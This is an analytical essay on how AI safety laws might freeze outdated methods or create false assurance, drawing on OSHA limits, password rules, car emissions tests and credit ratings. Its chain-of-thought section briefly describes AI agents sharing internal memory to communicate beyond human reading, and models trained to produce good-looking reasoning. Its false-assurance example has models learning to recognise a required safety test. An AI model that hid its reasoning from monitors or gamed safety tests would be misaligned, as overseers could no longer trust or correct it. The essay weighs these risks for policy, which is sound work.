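In 1971 OSHA adopted about 400 limits on the amount of a chemical that workers may breathe. It took them from older federal rules, which had copied a 1968 list by a private association of industrial hygienists. Congress had given the new agency two years to adopt existing standards without following its normal procedure, and required it to constantly improve them. OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014) calls the limits "frozen". ISHN's *OSHA* (2015) reports that 95% of them had not changed since 1971.

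In 1989 OSHA tried to strengthen its chemical limits with a single rule that lowered 212 of them and added 164 for chemicals it had never regulated. It estimated that the rule would prevent 683 deaths a year. Some industry groups sued because they thought the evidence was too thin, and unions sued partly because they thought several of the limits were too weak. Together they contested 23 of the 428 limits. In 1992 a federal appeals court threw out the whole rule because OSHA had not shown, chemical by chemical and industry by industry, that each new limit was necessary and feasible.

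This standard took 15 months, the quickest of the 58 that GAO timed. GAO found only two that opponents had wholly overturned, this one and a rule on ergonomics. OSHA had also hurried the ergonomics rule, using nearly 50 staff instead of the usual five to finish it within a year of the proposal, and Congress then cancelled it. Two cases don't prove that fast rules fail, and OSHA finished other standards in under two years, but they are worth considering when a bill gives officials 180 days.

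After the court's decision, OSHA worked on far fewer chemicals at a time. In 1995 it picked 60 priority chemicals, cut the list to 20 and then to seven, and studied those for several years. It issued no new limits for the seven because companies had already reduced exposure to some of them and the remaining analysis would have cost too much. OSHA says it has set complete new standards with limits for only 16 substances since 1970.

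The limits froze mainly because OSHA could copy 400 of them in 1971 without justifying each one, but needed a full scientific and economic case to change any. Vested interests explain surprisingly little of the freeze. When OSHA met industry and labour representatives in the 1990s, almost all agreed that the limits needed updating, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce said so again in 2011.

The difference between the two agencies' duties supports the same conclusion. EPA must review its limits on hazardous air pollutants at least every eight years, and it can require the technology that works without first proving how much harm each pollutant does. Congress set no schedule for OSHA to revise its rules, and courts review OSHA's evidence more strictly than they review the evidence for most agencies' rules.

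On this evidence, an AI mandate is most likely to stay unchanged if officials can adopt an existing industry test quickly but must prove a great deal before replacing it. A rule that referred to the current edition of a standard would avoid part of the problem. The hygienists' association had revised its list many times by 1989, but the law still contained the 1968 figures.

The old limits have remained a minimum. OSHA says many large companies have added stricter limits of their own, and California enforces an extensive list that goes beyond the federal one. But OSHA warns that workers may be at risk even from exposures that comply with its rules.

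### Whether small laws lead to larger ones

Cars and chemicals are only two cases, and an advocate for either side could find others. Michael Dickens, who wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, briefly reviewed the literature in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* (2026) and found the evidence on whether weak rules lead to strong ones inconclusive. Weak rules have sometimes come before strong ones and sometimes not. Even when they did, a change in public attitudes may have caused both.

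The most rigorous research he found was a 1983 review of studies on the "foot-in-the-door" effect, the idea that people who agree to a small request will more readily agree to a large one. The results were mixed, and some showed the opposite effect. The research also doesn't fit this question well, because a person who has signed a petition may want to appear consistent when the next request comes, whereas a legislature's members change with each election and lobbyists try to influence them.

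Dickens also describes the opposite possibility, which he calls regulation fatigue: politicians may say they already have rules and see no need for more. He thinks time spent campaigning for weak rules could go to strong ones, but he doesn't apply this to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because no stronger bill was competing with them. Overall, he thinks weak rules are worth having but strong ones are a lot better.

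His argument for weak rules relies less on momentum than on the information they provide. A government that later wants to restrict dangerous AI will have to know which companies can build it, and a reporting duty would let it find out. That benefit would remain even if the first law did nothing to change politicians' minds.

### From California to Illinois

The American state laws seem at first to be getting stronger. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed in December with faster incident reports and a dedicated office, and Illinois added the yearly audit in July 2026. Both additions came within ten months of SB 53, much faster than car or chemical rules have ever been strengthened.

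None of these states tightened its own law, however. California's duties are the same as they were in 2025, and New York's final Act is weaker than the version its legislature first passed. But a developer that operates in all three states will face everything the three have added. The effect on companies is something like a ratchet, because a single legislature could not reduce the combined requirements much by repealing its own law.

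Dickens's problem of cause and effect applies here too, because it is unclear whether SB 53, the first law, caused the others. The shared wording shows that it at least saved the later drafters some work, but Illinois lawmakers may have wanted to act anyway, for the same reasons as their colleagues in California.

Counting only the states that passed laws would also make the pattern look stronger than it is. Utah considered a similar bill, with a public safety plan, incident reports within 15 days and a right for whistleblowers to sue. It would have gone further than California by requiring a child-protection plan for popular chatbots. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a state House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the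 Senate. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary and plans to bring the bill back.

Colorado weakened its broad 2024 law on AI systems that make important decisions about people. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, says the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The 2024 law covered a different subject from SB 53, but it was also a first law that people expected to improve with time. It drew more opposition because it imposed heavier duties on many more companies. The laws that have survived so far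 have lighter requirements.

### Floor or ceiling in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July 2026, would override state laws on outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois had just gone further than California in those areas. If Congress had passed such an override in the summer of 2025, none of the three state laws would exist in its present form.

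Critics had already objected to the three-year freeze in the June draft. Sacha Haworth, who directs the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Her claim that states would get nothing in return was too harsh, since the draft required licensed auditors to check the largest developers every six months, which no state does. Her point about the ceiling is harder to answer, because under the July bill only federal officials and Congress could have tightened the rules in those three areas.

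Congress has moved slowly on AI bills. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, as of September 2026, eleven related AI bills had cleared a House committee and none had reached the floor. Obernolte himself called it "a frustratingly slow process". At a December debate, Fiefia objected even to a three-year freeze, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He has a point in the case of a monitor that reads only a model's written reasoning, because such a monitor may lose half its power in months.

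On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a new outline that would turn the override into "floor preemption". State laws that protect people more than the federal Act would survive, and weaker ones would be overridden. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. So the federal proposal has become stricter in four months, at least on paper.

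According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill's full text had not been released as of 29 November, so there was no text to check this against. The wording will matter because somebody has to decide which law protects people more. Suppose the federal Act required an audit and incident reports within 15 days, and a state required reports within three days but no audit. The state's three-day deadline would survive if a court compared the laws clause by clause, but the state law might be overridden if the court compared them as a whole. To be safe, a state would have to copy the federal Act and then add to it.

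Companies would still face different rules in different states, which they want Congress to end. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at the December debate for one national standard, partly because small firms find it hardest to follow several. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, replied that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. The arrangement for cars lies between these positions, since it allowed only one other, stricter set of rules. Neither man seems to have proposed it for AI, and it would require Congress to pick a state to lead.

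One organisation that praised the July bill also asked Congress not to displace state laws until the federal replacements were ready. If the override came first and the federal rules came late, as the European standards did, neither set of rules could apply for a time.

The new version faces political obstacles too. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The July bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but their 56 Senate seats will fall short of the 60 votes that most bills need, and President Trump would have to sign the bill. His administration has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which suggests that a bill limiting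 state laws without imposing federal duties would fail as well. Meanwhile, the states can still add to their own laws, and California's first yearly advice on updating SB 53 is due by 1 January 2027.

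## When a required method crowds out a better one

Developers have to follow a rule until a legislature or an agency revises it, even if they have since found a better method. A developer that has found one must either pay for both methods or give one up. Displacement is the loss that results from giving up the better method.

### Paying for two methods

Suppose a developer spends $10 million a year looking for hidden flaws in the code its models write, and its own method catches 60 of every 100. A new law requires a standard test that costs $5 million and catches 40. If the managers won't raise the budget, only $5 million remains for the developer's own method, which then catches, say, 45.

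Whether the developer loses depends on how much the two methods overlap. If the standard test finds only flaws that the reduced method also finds, the total falls from 60 to 45. If the two methods miss flaws independently, 60% × 55% = 33% of flaws escape both, and the total rises to 67. A required test therefore does the most damage when the budget is fixed and the test looks for the same things as the better method, but less well.

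Managers who have to cut something will usually keep the required test, because skipping it breaks the law and outsiders rarely notice when a developer cuts back on a method that no law mentions. Gasser et al. (2026) write in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that developers already organise entire pipelines around benchmarks and safety audits, because these are public and matter in competition between companies. Most of that happened without a legal requirement, and a requirement would probably strengthen the habit.

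Auditors also strengthen this effect, because an audit firm trains its staff on the procedure that the law names, and a developer with a different method has to explain it to people who have never seen it. Something like this happened with passwords. An old federal standard from NIST's predecessor gave the example of a security officer who wants users to change their passwords at least every six months. A 1988 manual for computer auditors from Auerbach Publishers repeated the example almost word for word. Auditors who learned from it would have known how to check that passwords were changed every six months, but perhaps not how to assess a company that chose long passwords and kept them.

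A required method does not crowd out a better one if it is cheap or is part of the better one. A test costing $200,000 would take 2% of the $10 million budget. A monitor that reads both a model's reasoning and its actions needs full transcripts, so a developer who already runs one would pay almost nothing extra to comply with a duty to keep transcripts. Careless developers have no better method to lose, so nearly all of the risk falls on careful developers, who gain nothing from a minimum requirement.

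### Precise rules and open-ended duties

Lawyers distinguish a rule, such as "do not drive above 55 miles per hour", from a standard, such as "drive safely". (A standard here is an open-ended duty, unlike the technical standards that industry bodies write.) Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analysed the choice between them by cost. Lawmakers settle what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court or official settles what a standard requires afterwards. Rules cost more to write than standards but less to interpret and enforce. People are more likely to comply with a rule when they can easily work out what it requires of them.

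A precise rule is worth writing if many people will use it before it goes out of date. Suppose that writing a detailed test into law costs $10 million more than writing an open-ended duty, and that it saves $200,000 in lawyers' and assessors' time whenever a developer applies it. The rule pays for itself after 50 uses, which twelve developers releasing four models a year each would reach in just over a year. A speed limit applies to millions of drivers for decades, but a test for AI models may go out of date within its first year.

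A mandate that names a method is a rule in Kaplow's sense, easy to check but quick to go out of date. A plan mandate such as SB 53 is harder to classify. Each developer in effect writes its own precise rule and can update it, but nobody decides afterwards whether the plan was good enough, as a court would under a duty to take reasonable care.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, disputes the common view that fast technological change calls for equally fast lawmaking, and warns that prescriptive laws can do more damage than the change itself. This is a good argument against requiring a specific technique that may not last, but a much weaker one against a duty to report test results, which leaves the choice of technique open.

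### When the stand-in stops working

A precise rule usually regulates something easy to measure instead of what legislators care about. In *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, Winter and Bullock describe what happens when the two diverge. A speed limit, for example, stands in for safe driving. It catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but it is still useful because it is so easy to follow and enforce.

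The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 failed much faster, becoming obsolete less than six years after Congress passed it. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common household appliances, so it put a royalty on digital recording equipment. The Act's definition of a digital musical recording left out anything stored on a computer hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, the court held that the Act did not cover the player because it copied music from hard drives.

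American export controls on supercomputers lasted longer and are a closer parallel to AI. In 1991 officials defined a supercomputer as one that could exceed 195 million theoretical operations a second. They raised the threshold six times as ordinary computers improved, reaching 85 billion in 2000. But by the late 1990s buyers could link many ordinary computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, so no threshold could keep that computing power from foreign buyers. The government kept the measure until 2006, though according to LawAI it bore no significant relation to the purpose of the controls for nearly seven years.

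Officials had revised this rule about every 18 months, far more often than most of the rules in the previous section. The rule still failed, because they kept changing the number when the measure itself had stopped working. Winter and Bullock expect computing thresholds for AI models, like the one in the state AI laws, to fail in a similar way.

### Forced password changes

For years, many organisations made people change their passwords every few months. The practice shows how a named security method can spread, and how long it can stay in use despite evidence against it.

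The best-known source of these password rules is *Electronic Authentication Guideline* by Burr, Dodson and Polk (2004), written for federal agencies, which press accounts date to 2003. According to Reilly (2017), in *Why Your 'Strong' Password Isn't That Strong*, its appendix recommended using a mix of characters and changing passwords every 90 days. The guideline did not bind private companies, but many copied it into their own policies. Bill Burr had looked for data to base the advice on and found none, and he was under pressure to finish, according to The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong*.

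Requiring regular password changes was reasonable at the time. Cracking a password could take months, so a change might make the attacker start again. It would also lock out an intruder who had stolen the password without anyone noticing.

Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested the second of these benefits by trying to work out new passwords from old ones on more than 7,700 accounts. According to IT Pro's *Expiring passwords fail to lock out hackers*, they could break roughly 41% of passwords from an old one in under three seconds. Users tended to make the smallest change the system would accept. Schneier, in *Frequent Password Changes Is a Bad Security Idea*, quotes the Federal Trade Commission's chief technologist, who explained that "tarheels#1" often became "tArheels#1" and then "taRheels#1".

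The changes may still have had some value, since the quick attack failed in more than half of cases. The stronger complaint is that expiry used up people's limited patience for passwords on small variations instead of on one strong password. Burr said the advice "just drives people bananas and they don't pick good passwords". Users' patience is the limited resource here, like the developer's budget of $10 million. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter suggested that organisations drop expiry and ask users for more effort in return.

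The old password advice may still have made the weakest passwords stronger. Sophos, a security company, argues on its news site that it wasn't bad advice for 2003, when many people chose passwords like "password123". But Sophos mainly defends the requirement to mix characters, and it claims an advantage only over users who took no care at all.

According to the information security blog Bentham's Gaze, British guidance changed in 2015, and NIST's complete rewrite of its own guideline in June 2017 largely followed it. The 2017 text said that organisations "should not" require routine password changes. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) says they "shall not", and tells them to force a change only when there is evidence that someone has compromised the password. The revision took almost four years and involved two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments. Official advice had recommended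 routine changes 21 years before it forbade them.

Other bodies moved more slowly. The payment card industry's security standard, which card companies impose on businesses by contract, required staff to change passwords every 90 days. Its 2022 version kept that rule for accounts protected only by a password, but accepted continuous analysis of an account's security as an alternative. Businesses could follow the older version until March 2024, almost seven years after NIST's reversal. Once other organisations have copied a technique into contracts, audit manuals and software, the organisation that first recommended it can't withdraw it by publishing a correction.

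### China's tests for generative AI

China has the most detailed named-method rules for AI now in use. Its law requires filings and security assessments for AI services that could influence public opinion or social order, as Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*. In early 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee published a technical text that spells out what the assessment involves, and a national standard that incorporated most of it came into force in November 2025. Such standards are formally recommendations, but a provider that wants its filing accepted has good reason to follow them. The table gives the main figures in the 2024 text.

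| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | It refuses at most 5% |

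These numbers make compliance easy to check, and some are well designed. A provider could pass the fourth test by making its model refuse anything sensitive, but it would then fail the fifth. Pairing measures this way makes each a better stand-in for good judgment.

Reading 4,000 items measures the quality of the data to within about 0.6 percentage points, however large the collection is. But a collection of a billion items with a 96% pass rate can still contain 40 million bad ones. The refusal sample is so small that a model with a true refusal rate of 93% on forbidden questions would pass by luck about one time in ten. The provider also writes its own question bank, so a high score may partly reflect easy questions.

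The rules don't seem to crowd out much directly. The human reading in the table totals about 5,600 items, which would take one person around five weeks at two minutes each. The text also requires providers to check answers with keyword lists, human readers and automatic classifiers. Keyword lists add little for a provider with an excellent classifier, but they cost almost nothing to run.

Developers' attention to other risks may be a bigger loss. The 31 risks that the text requires the questions to cover concern what a model writes, such as politically forbidden content, discrimination or violations of other people's rights. None is about a model that deceives its developer. Few of the Chinese developers in Concordia AI's survey had published results of risk evaluations. The content rules may have displaced that work, but a simpler explanation is that these developers would not have published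 results without the rules either. Only a comparison of the same developers before and after the rules could show which explanation is right.

### Requiring models to reason readably

Some researchers want governments to stop developers from building models whose reasoning people can't read. Such a rule would protect chain-of-thought monitoring, which has weakened since 2025, without necessarily requiring anyone to do it. The closest thing to a blueprint comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe a coordination problem, since no company wants to be the only one paying for readable models. They set out three ways to solve it:

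- Developers could make a voluntary agreement, which may be enough if readability costs little.
- A national or state government could require readable reasoning in every sufficiently advanced model, or refuse to buy models without it.
- Governments could sign an international agreement, in case a domestic rule pushes development abroad.

The choice depends on how much readability costs the developer compared with its value to society. Nobody can measure that cost until unreadable models outperform readable ones. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a post by one of the report's co-authors, describes an informal survey of technical people in AI safety. Their median guess was that unreadable reasoning would make AI ten times more efficient by the time it reached general human ability, though the answers varied hugely. If that were right, a developer bound by the rule would have to spend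 $1 billion to match a rival spending $100 million. The co-author thinks coordination would probably fail if the gap were more than about threefold.

The survey is weak evidence because its sample was haphazard and respondents were guessing about designs that barely existed. Still, their median guess is more than three times the level at which the co-author expects coordination to break down.

The post also describes how the rule could backfire. If every developer kept its models readable for three years and one country then dropped the rule, companies could immediately put all the computing power they had built up into the designs they had avoided. AI capabilities might then jump suddenly and dangerously, whereas without the rule the same gains would have arrived gradually. However, researchers would have had better-understood models to study and use for sensitive safety work during those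 three years. The co-author was undecided but leaned towards preserving readability.

A mandate could also backfire more immediately if developers that must show readable reasoning train their models to write reasoning that looks good, a practice the Frontier Model Forum asks developers to avoid. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, an OpenAI researcher says most policy interventions in this area have "complex trade-offs".

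How legislators define readability therefore matters a great deal. If they required the transformer design by name, they would repeat the mistake of the 1992 recording law, since a new design might be perfectly readable and a modified transformer might not. They could instead cap "opaque serial depth", the amount of computation between readable steps, which Redwood Research wants companies to report. But Redwood warns that AI agents could share parts of their internal memory, which would let them communicate in a form people can't read while adding little to that number. The supercomputer rules had a similar problem, since a limit on each machine does little to limit what several linked machines can do.

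Redwood's own proposal is closer to a plan mandate, although it is addressed to companies, not legislators. Each company would publish a policy saying which designs it considers risky, what evidence would persuade it that such a design was still readable, and how it would trade readability against performance. Outside experts would then test the company's claims with their own experiments. Delaney and colleagues likewise recommend some steps regardless of how much performance readability turns out to sacrifice. Besides published monitorability tests, they want governments to prepare to verify compliance, and researchers to look for ways to monitor unreadable designs in case efforts to avoid them fail.

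If the law banned unreadable designs, developers would have less reason to pay for research into reading a model's internal calculations, which would be the main defence once the ban ended. The ban would displace little other oversight, since developers could still monitor actions or use any other method.

### Clauses that leave room for a better method

An equivalence clause lets a developer replace the required method with one that works at least as well. Since 1970, American workplace law has let employers ask OSHA for a permanent exemption from a standard by proving that their own method keeps workers equally safe. The payment card industry's alternative to 90-day password changes works on the same principle.

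With AI, the difficulty is proving that a new method is equivalent to the required one. A developer could plant 200 hidden flaws in code and run both methods on them. If its own method caught 120 and the required one caught 80, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. But if the true rates were 42% and 40%, it would take roughly 4,800 flaws for each method to show the difference with reasonable confidence. Planted flaws may also differ from the ones that models create. The equivalence clause therefore helps most when the new method is much better, which is also when crowding it out does the most harm. The clause needs an official who can judge the evidence, and it would be wise to let developers use the new method while the official decides.

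The "state of the art" wording in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act avoids the need for an application. But a developer may not know what the duty requires until the AI Office objects, a drawback Kaplow identifies in open-ended standards. Guidance can reduce that uncertainty without fixing the technique in law. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, three AI governance researchers, note that technical standards are quicker to update than regulation, though the bodies that write them prefer uniformity to experiment. A reader replied that standards mostly spread what leading companies already do and rarely push those companies to do more.

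That reply points to a weakness in the wording, because the state of the art can also decline. If all the leading developers adopted designs with unreadable reasoning, the best available monitoring would be worse than it was in 2025, and a developer using it would still comply. A legislature that wanted to keep readable reasoning would have to require it explicitly.

Winter and Bullock also recommend writing a rule's purpose into its text, so that courts can interpret an outdated term sensibly, though they admit there is little evidence on how well this works. A purpose clause might have brought the Rio player under the recording law, but it would not have helped with supercomputers, where the rule was clear and no longer useful.

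An expiry date works well for a required test if it applies only to the test. The law could require every developer to look for hidden flaws, name one test for the first year, and let that test lapse unless the regulator renews it. If the test's power halved every six months, a quarter would remain when it lapsed, and the duty to look for hidden flaws would continue. Expiry is riskier for a ban on unreadable designs, because it would give companies a date on which to launch the designs they had held back. A regulator could loosen the limit in small steps instead, but it would need a measure that still worked at each step. One candidate, opaque serial depth, would stop working if agents began sharing their internal memories.

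## How a weak required check creates false assurance

A required test can do harm even if it is cheap and displaces nothing else. It can create false assurance, which is more trust in a system than the test justifies. This happens when developers keep passing a test that has stopped working and people who know nothing about the test act on the result.

Suppose a hospital group uses a coding model to maintain its booking software. After the model passes the required test for hidden flaws, the group lets it work on patient records too. One engineer now reviews its code instead of two, and the group's insurer lowers the premium. These decisions may be sensible if the test is as good as people think, but they mean that a flaw the test missed can do more damage and will probably take longer to find.

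The test still keeps some flawed models away from hospitals, so it does harm overall only if the extra exposure outweighs that benefit.

### How much extra exposure cancels the benefit

All the numbers in this example are invented. Developers have built 100 models, ten of which have a serious hidden flaw. The test never fails a sound model, and nobody releases a model that fails.

| | No test | Fresh test | Decayed test |
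|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flawed models caught | 0 | 60% | 20% |
| Models released | 100 | 94 | 98 |
| Flawed models among them | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Chance that a released model is flawed | 10% | 4.3% | 8.2% |
| Exposure that cancels the benefit | – | 2.5 times | 1.25 times |

When the test is new, four of the 94 models that pass it are flawed, so a passing model has a 4.3% chance of being flawed. Newer models then learn to recognise the test, and it catches only two of the ten flawed models. Eight of the 98 models that pass are now flawed, which raises the chance to 8.2%. Every developer still reports a pass on the same test, so the public still believes the chance is 4.3%.

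Exposure is how much people use a model multiplied by how much harm a flaw does before someone catches it. The decayed test lets eight flawed models reach customers instead of ten, so it still reduces harm as long as each model gets less than 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25 times the exposure it would have had without a test. The fresh test lets four through, so its limit is 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 times. In general the limit is 1 ÷ (1 − catch rate), regardless of how common flaws are.

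A limit of 1.25 is easy to exceed. If passing the check brings in 10% more customers, and customers review the model's work a little less, so that each flaw does 15% more harm, exposure rises by a factor of 1.10 × 1.15, or about 1.27.

Customers' outdated belief about the risk matters more than the test's decay. Suppose customers use a model in inverse proportion to the risk they think it carries. If they believe the risk has dropped from 10% to 4.3%, they use each model 2.35 times as much. With the fresh test, the four remaining flawed models then do as much harm as 9.4 flawed models did before the test, slightly less than the original ten. With the decayed test, eight flawed models remain and do as much harm as 18.8, nearly double the original harm. If customers knew that the true risk was 8.2%, they would increase their use by only about 22%, and those eight models would do as much harm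 as 9.8.

This arithmetic leaves out the benefits of using these models. Some customers would knowingly accept a risk of 8.2%, so extra use counts against the test only to the extent that people would give it up if they knew the true figure.

### Insurers who rely on the pass

If a flaw leads to a $10 million claim, an insurer who believes the risk is 4.3% will think it needs about $430,000 per customer to cover claims. It actually needs about $820,000, so the premium is too low and the customer has less reason to be careful.

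An insurer that loses money this way has a reason to stop trusting the pass and inspect the model itself, so insurance could be a remedy for false assurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews the evidence on whether insurers make their customers more careful. Some have audited customers, enforced safety codes and paid for safety research. Others have underpriced policies to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes to avoid liability. Insurance also makes people less careful because someone else pays for accidents, so insurers reduce harm only when their efforts outweigh this effect.

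Trout concludes that insurers could do a lot of good in frontier AI, but only if governments intervene. He favours a narrow mandate covering catastrophic risks, with one specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers. He works for a company in the AI insurance business, though he says it did not fund the research.

The remedy is likely to work best where losses are frequent. An insurer covering a hospital whose software fails twice a year soon learns that its price is wrong. But when the danger is a single disaster that may never happen, an insurer can rely on a pass from a worthless check for a decade and still look prudent.

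### A car test that drifted away from the road

European carmakers must measure the carbon dioxide emissions of new models in a laboratory. In 2009 the European Union set binding limits on each manufacturer's average laboratory figure. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has compared the laboratory figures with drivers' actual fuel use, which determines how much a car emits.

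The emissions in the table come from Tietge, Díaz and colleagues' *From Laboratory to Road* (2019), which estimated the road values from the records of German drivers. The gap is the difference between the road and official values as a share of the official value.

| Year | Official figure (grams per km) | On the road (grams per km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2003 | 166 | 181 | 9% |
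| 2005 | 163 | 182 | 12% |
| 2007 | 159 | 180 | 13% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2011 | 136 | 168 | 24% |
| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 37% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

Official emissions fell by 30% (51 grams) over these years, but emissions on the road fell by only 10% (19 grams). A larger sample of 1.3 million cars in eight countries showed a similar gap between official and on-road emissions, which grew from 8% to 39%. Carmakers met their 2015 limit of 130 grams two years early, but their new cars then emitted about 166 grams on the road.

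The gap grew by about one percentage point a year from 2001 to 2007 and about three a year from 2009 to 2015, after the limits became binding. Tietge and colleagues attribute most of the growth to manufacturers who tuned cars for the test and used its loopholes. For example, manufacturers supplied the settings that simulate air and tyre resistance in the laboratory, but independent testers measured higher resistance for the same cars. The test procedure had not changed since the 1990s.

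Even so, the flawed test probably did some good. Road emissions fell by only two grams in the six years to 2007, when manufacturers were regulating themselves, and by 16 grams in the next eight years. Fuel prices and the recession may explain part of the difference.

The false figures also caused harm. The average buyer paid about €400 a year more for fuel than the official figure implied. Eleven governments that based car taxes on official emissions lost about €10 billion in 2016. Manufacturers that reported realistic figures had to spend more to meet the same limit. On the measure used above, the misleading figures would have had to lead people to drive about 12% further to cancel the fall in emissions per kilometre. The ICCT studied fuel use per kilometre, not distance driven, so its study doesn't show whether people drove further.

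Europe replaced the test from 2017, and the new one is much better for ordinary cars. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, used data from fuel meters that all new cars have had to carry since 2021. For about 8 million cars, they found a gap of 18% in 2021 and 19% in 2023. The drivers' records gave a gap of only about 12% for 2023, so the older estimates, which relied on volunteers, probably did not exaggerate the gap.

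The new test greatly understated emissions from plug-in hybrids, which can run on either a battery or fuel. Their road emissions were 265% above the official value in 2021 and 401% above it in 2023, mainly because the test assumed that owners would drive on electricity far more than they do. For all new cars except zero-emission ones, official emissions fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, while road emissions fell by 1%.

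Officials can now see such errors and correct them, and the next correction for hybrids is due in 2027. But legislators may block corrections even after an error has been measured. *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (electrive, 2026) reports that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections.

### Credit ratings that became legal permission

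In the car case, buyers and tax officials relied on a misleading number. American financial regulators went further and let banks take on more risk when a security had a high credit rating.

A credit rating is a private agency's grade for how likely a borrower is to repay, and triple-A is the best. American bank regulators began relying on ratings in the 1930s, when they barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals treated as speculative. Other regulators later wrote ratings into their own rules. Under a 2001 rule, a bank generally needed $4 of capital (its owners' money, which absorbs losses) for every $100 of ordinary home loans. It needed only $1.60 for every $100 of top-rated securities made from such loans, so the same capital could support 2.5 times as much lending. That multiple is also the limit for the fresh test in the example above, but the ratings were far from fresh.

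The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Many of the downgraded securities kept paying, but banks had set aside capital on the assumption that nearly all triple-A securities were safe.

The legal privilege was one of several causes. Investors trusted ratings even when no law required it, and the companies selling the securities paid for the ratings, which gave the agencies a reason to rate generously. It is hard to say how much smaller the losses would have been if no rule had mentioned ratings.

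Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and use other standards of creditworthiness. Agencies took years to do this, and the Securities and Exchange Commission did not remove ratings from one of its trading rules until 2023. Investors still use ratings, because the Act removed only the ratings' legal privileges.

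A law can therefore require a check without rewarding anyone who passes it. None of the three state AI laws lets a developer do more after a good audit. A law would be closer to the bank rule if it shielded developers from lawsuits once they had passed, or limited government purchases to models that had passed.

### What an Illinois audit certifies

Lawyers already describe the yearly audit that Illinois will require under SB 315 in different ways. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) quotes the statute as requiring an "audit of compliance" with the section on safety plans. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Cooley describe an audit of compliance with the whole Act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* first calls it a "safety" audit "of frontier AI models", but then describes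 a check of the plan requirements. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, auditors will examine "model risks and mitigations".

The narrow reading, in which the auditor does not judge the plan itself, seems right, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) adopts the same reading. So if a plan promises to run the test for hidden flaws on every model, an auditor can truthfully report full compliance in a year when the share of flaws the test catches has fallen from 60% to 20%.

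The value of an audit also depends on how the plan is worded. The centre quotes a typical promise, "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor can meaningfully check because a company that solicits nothing has still kept it. A developer with a vague plan could get a cleaner report than a rival that made precise commitments and missed one.

An audit of this kind can still reduce risk by making developers do what they promised. If, without an auditor, the developers of the ten flawed models would run the fresh test on only half of them, they would catch three and release seven. With an auditor, they would test all ten and release four. The audit then reduces risk unless exposure rises to more than 7 ÷ 4 = 1.75 times its level without the audit. With the decayed test, the audit reduces the number released only from nine to eight, and the limit falls to about 1.13. If the developers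 would have run every test anyway, the audit catches nothing new, and any misplaced trust only adds risk.

Under the Illinois format, auditors will have to give a reason for each deviation they report and explain their method, and the lead auditor must sign the report. This makes it harder to reduce an audit to a single reassuring word. By comparison, the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, makes auditors give an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

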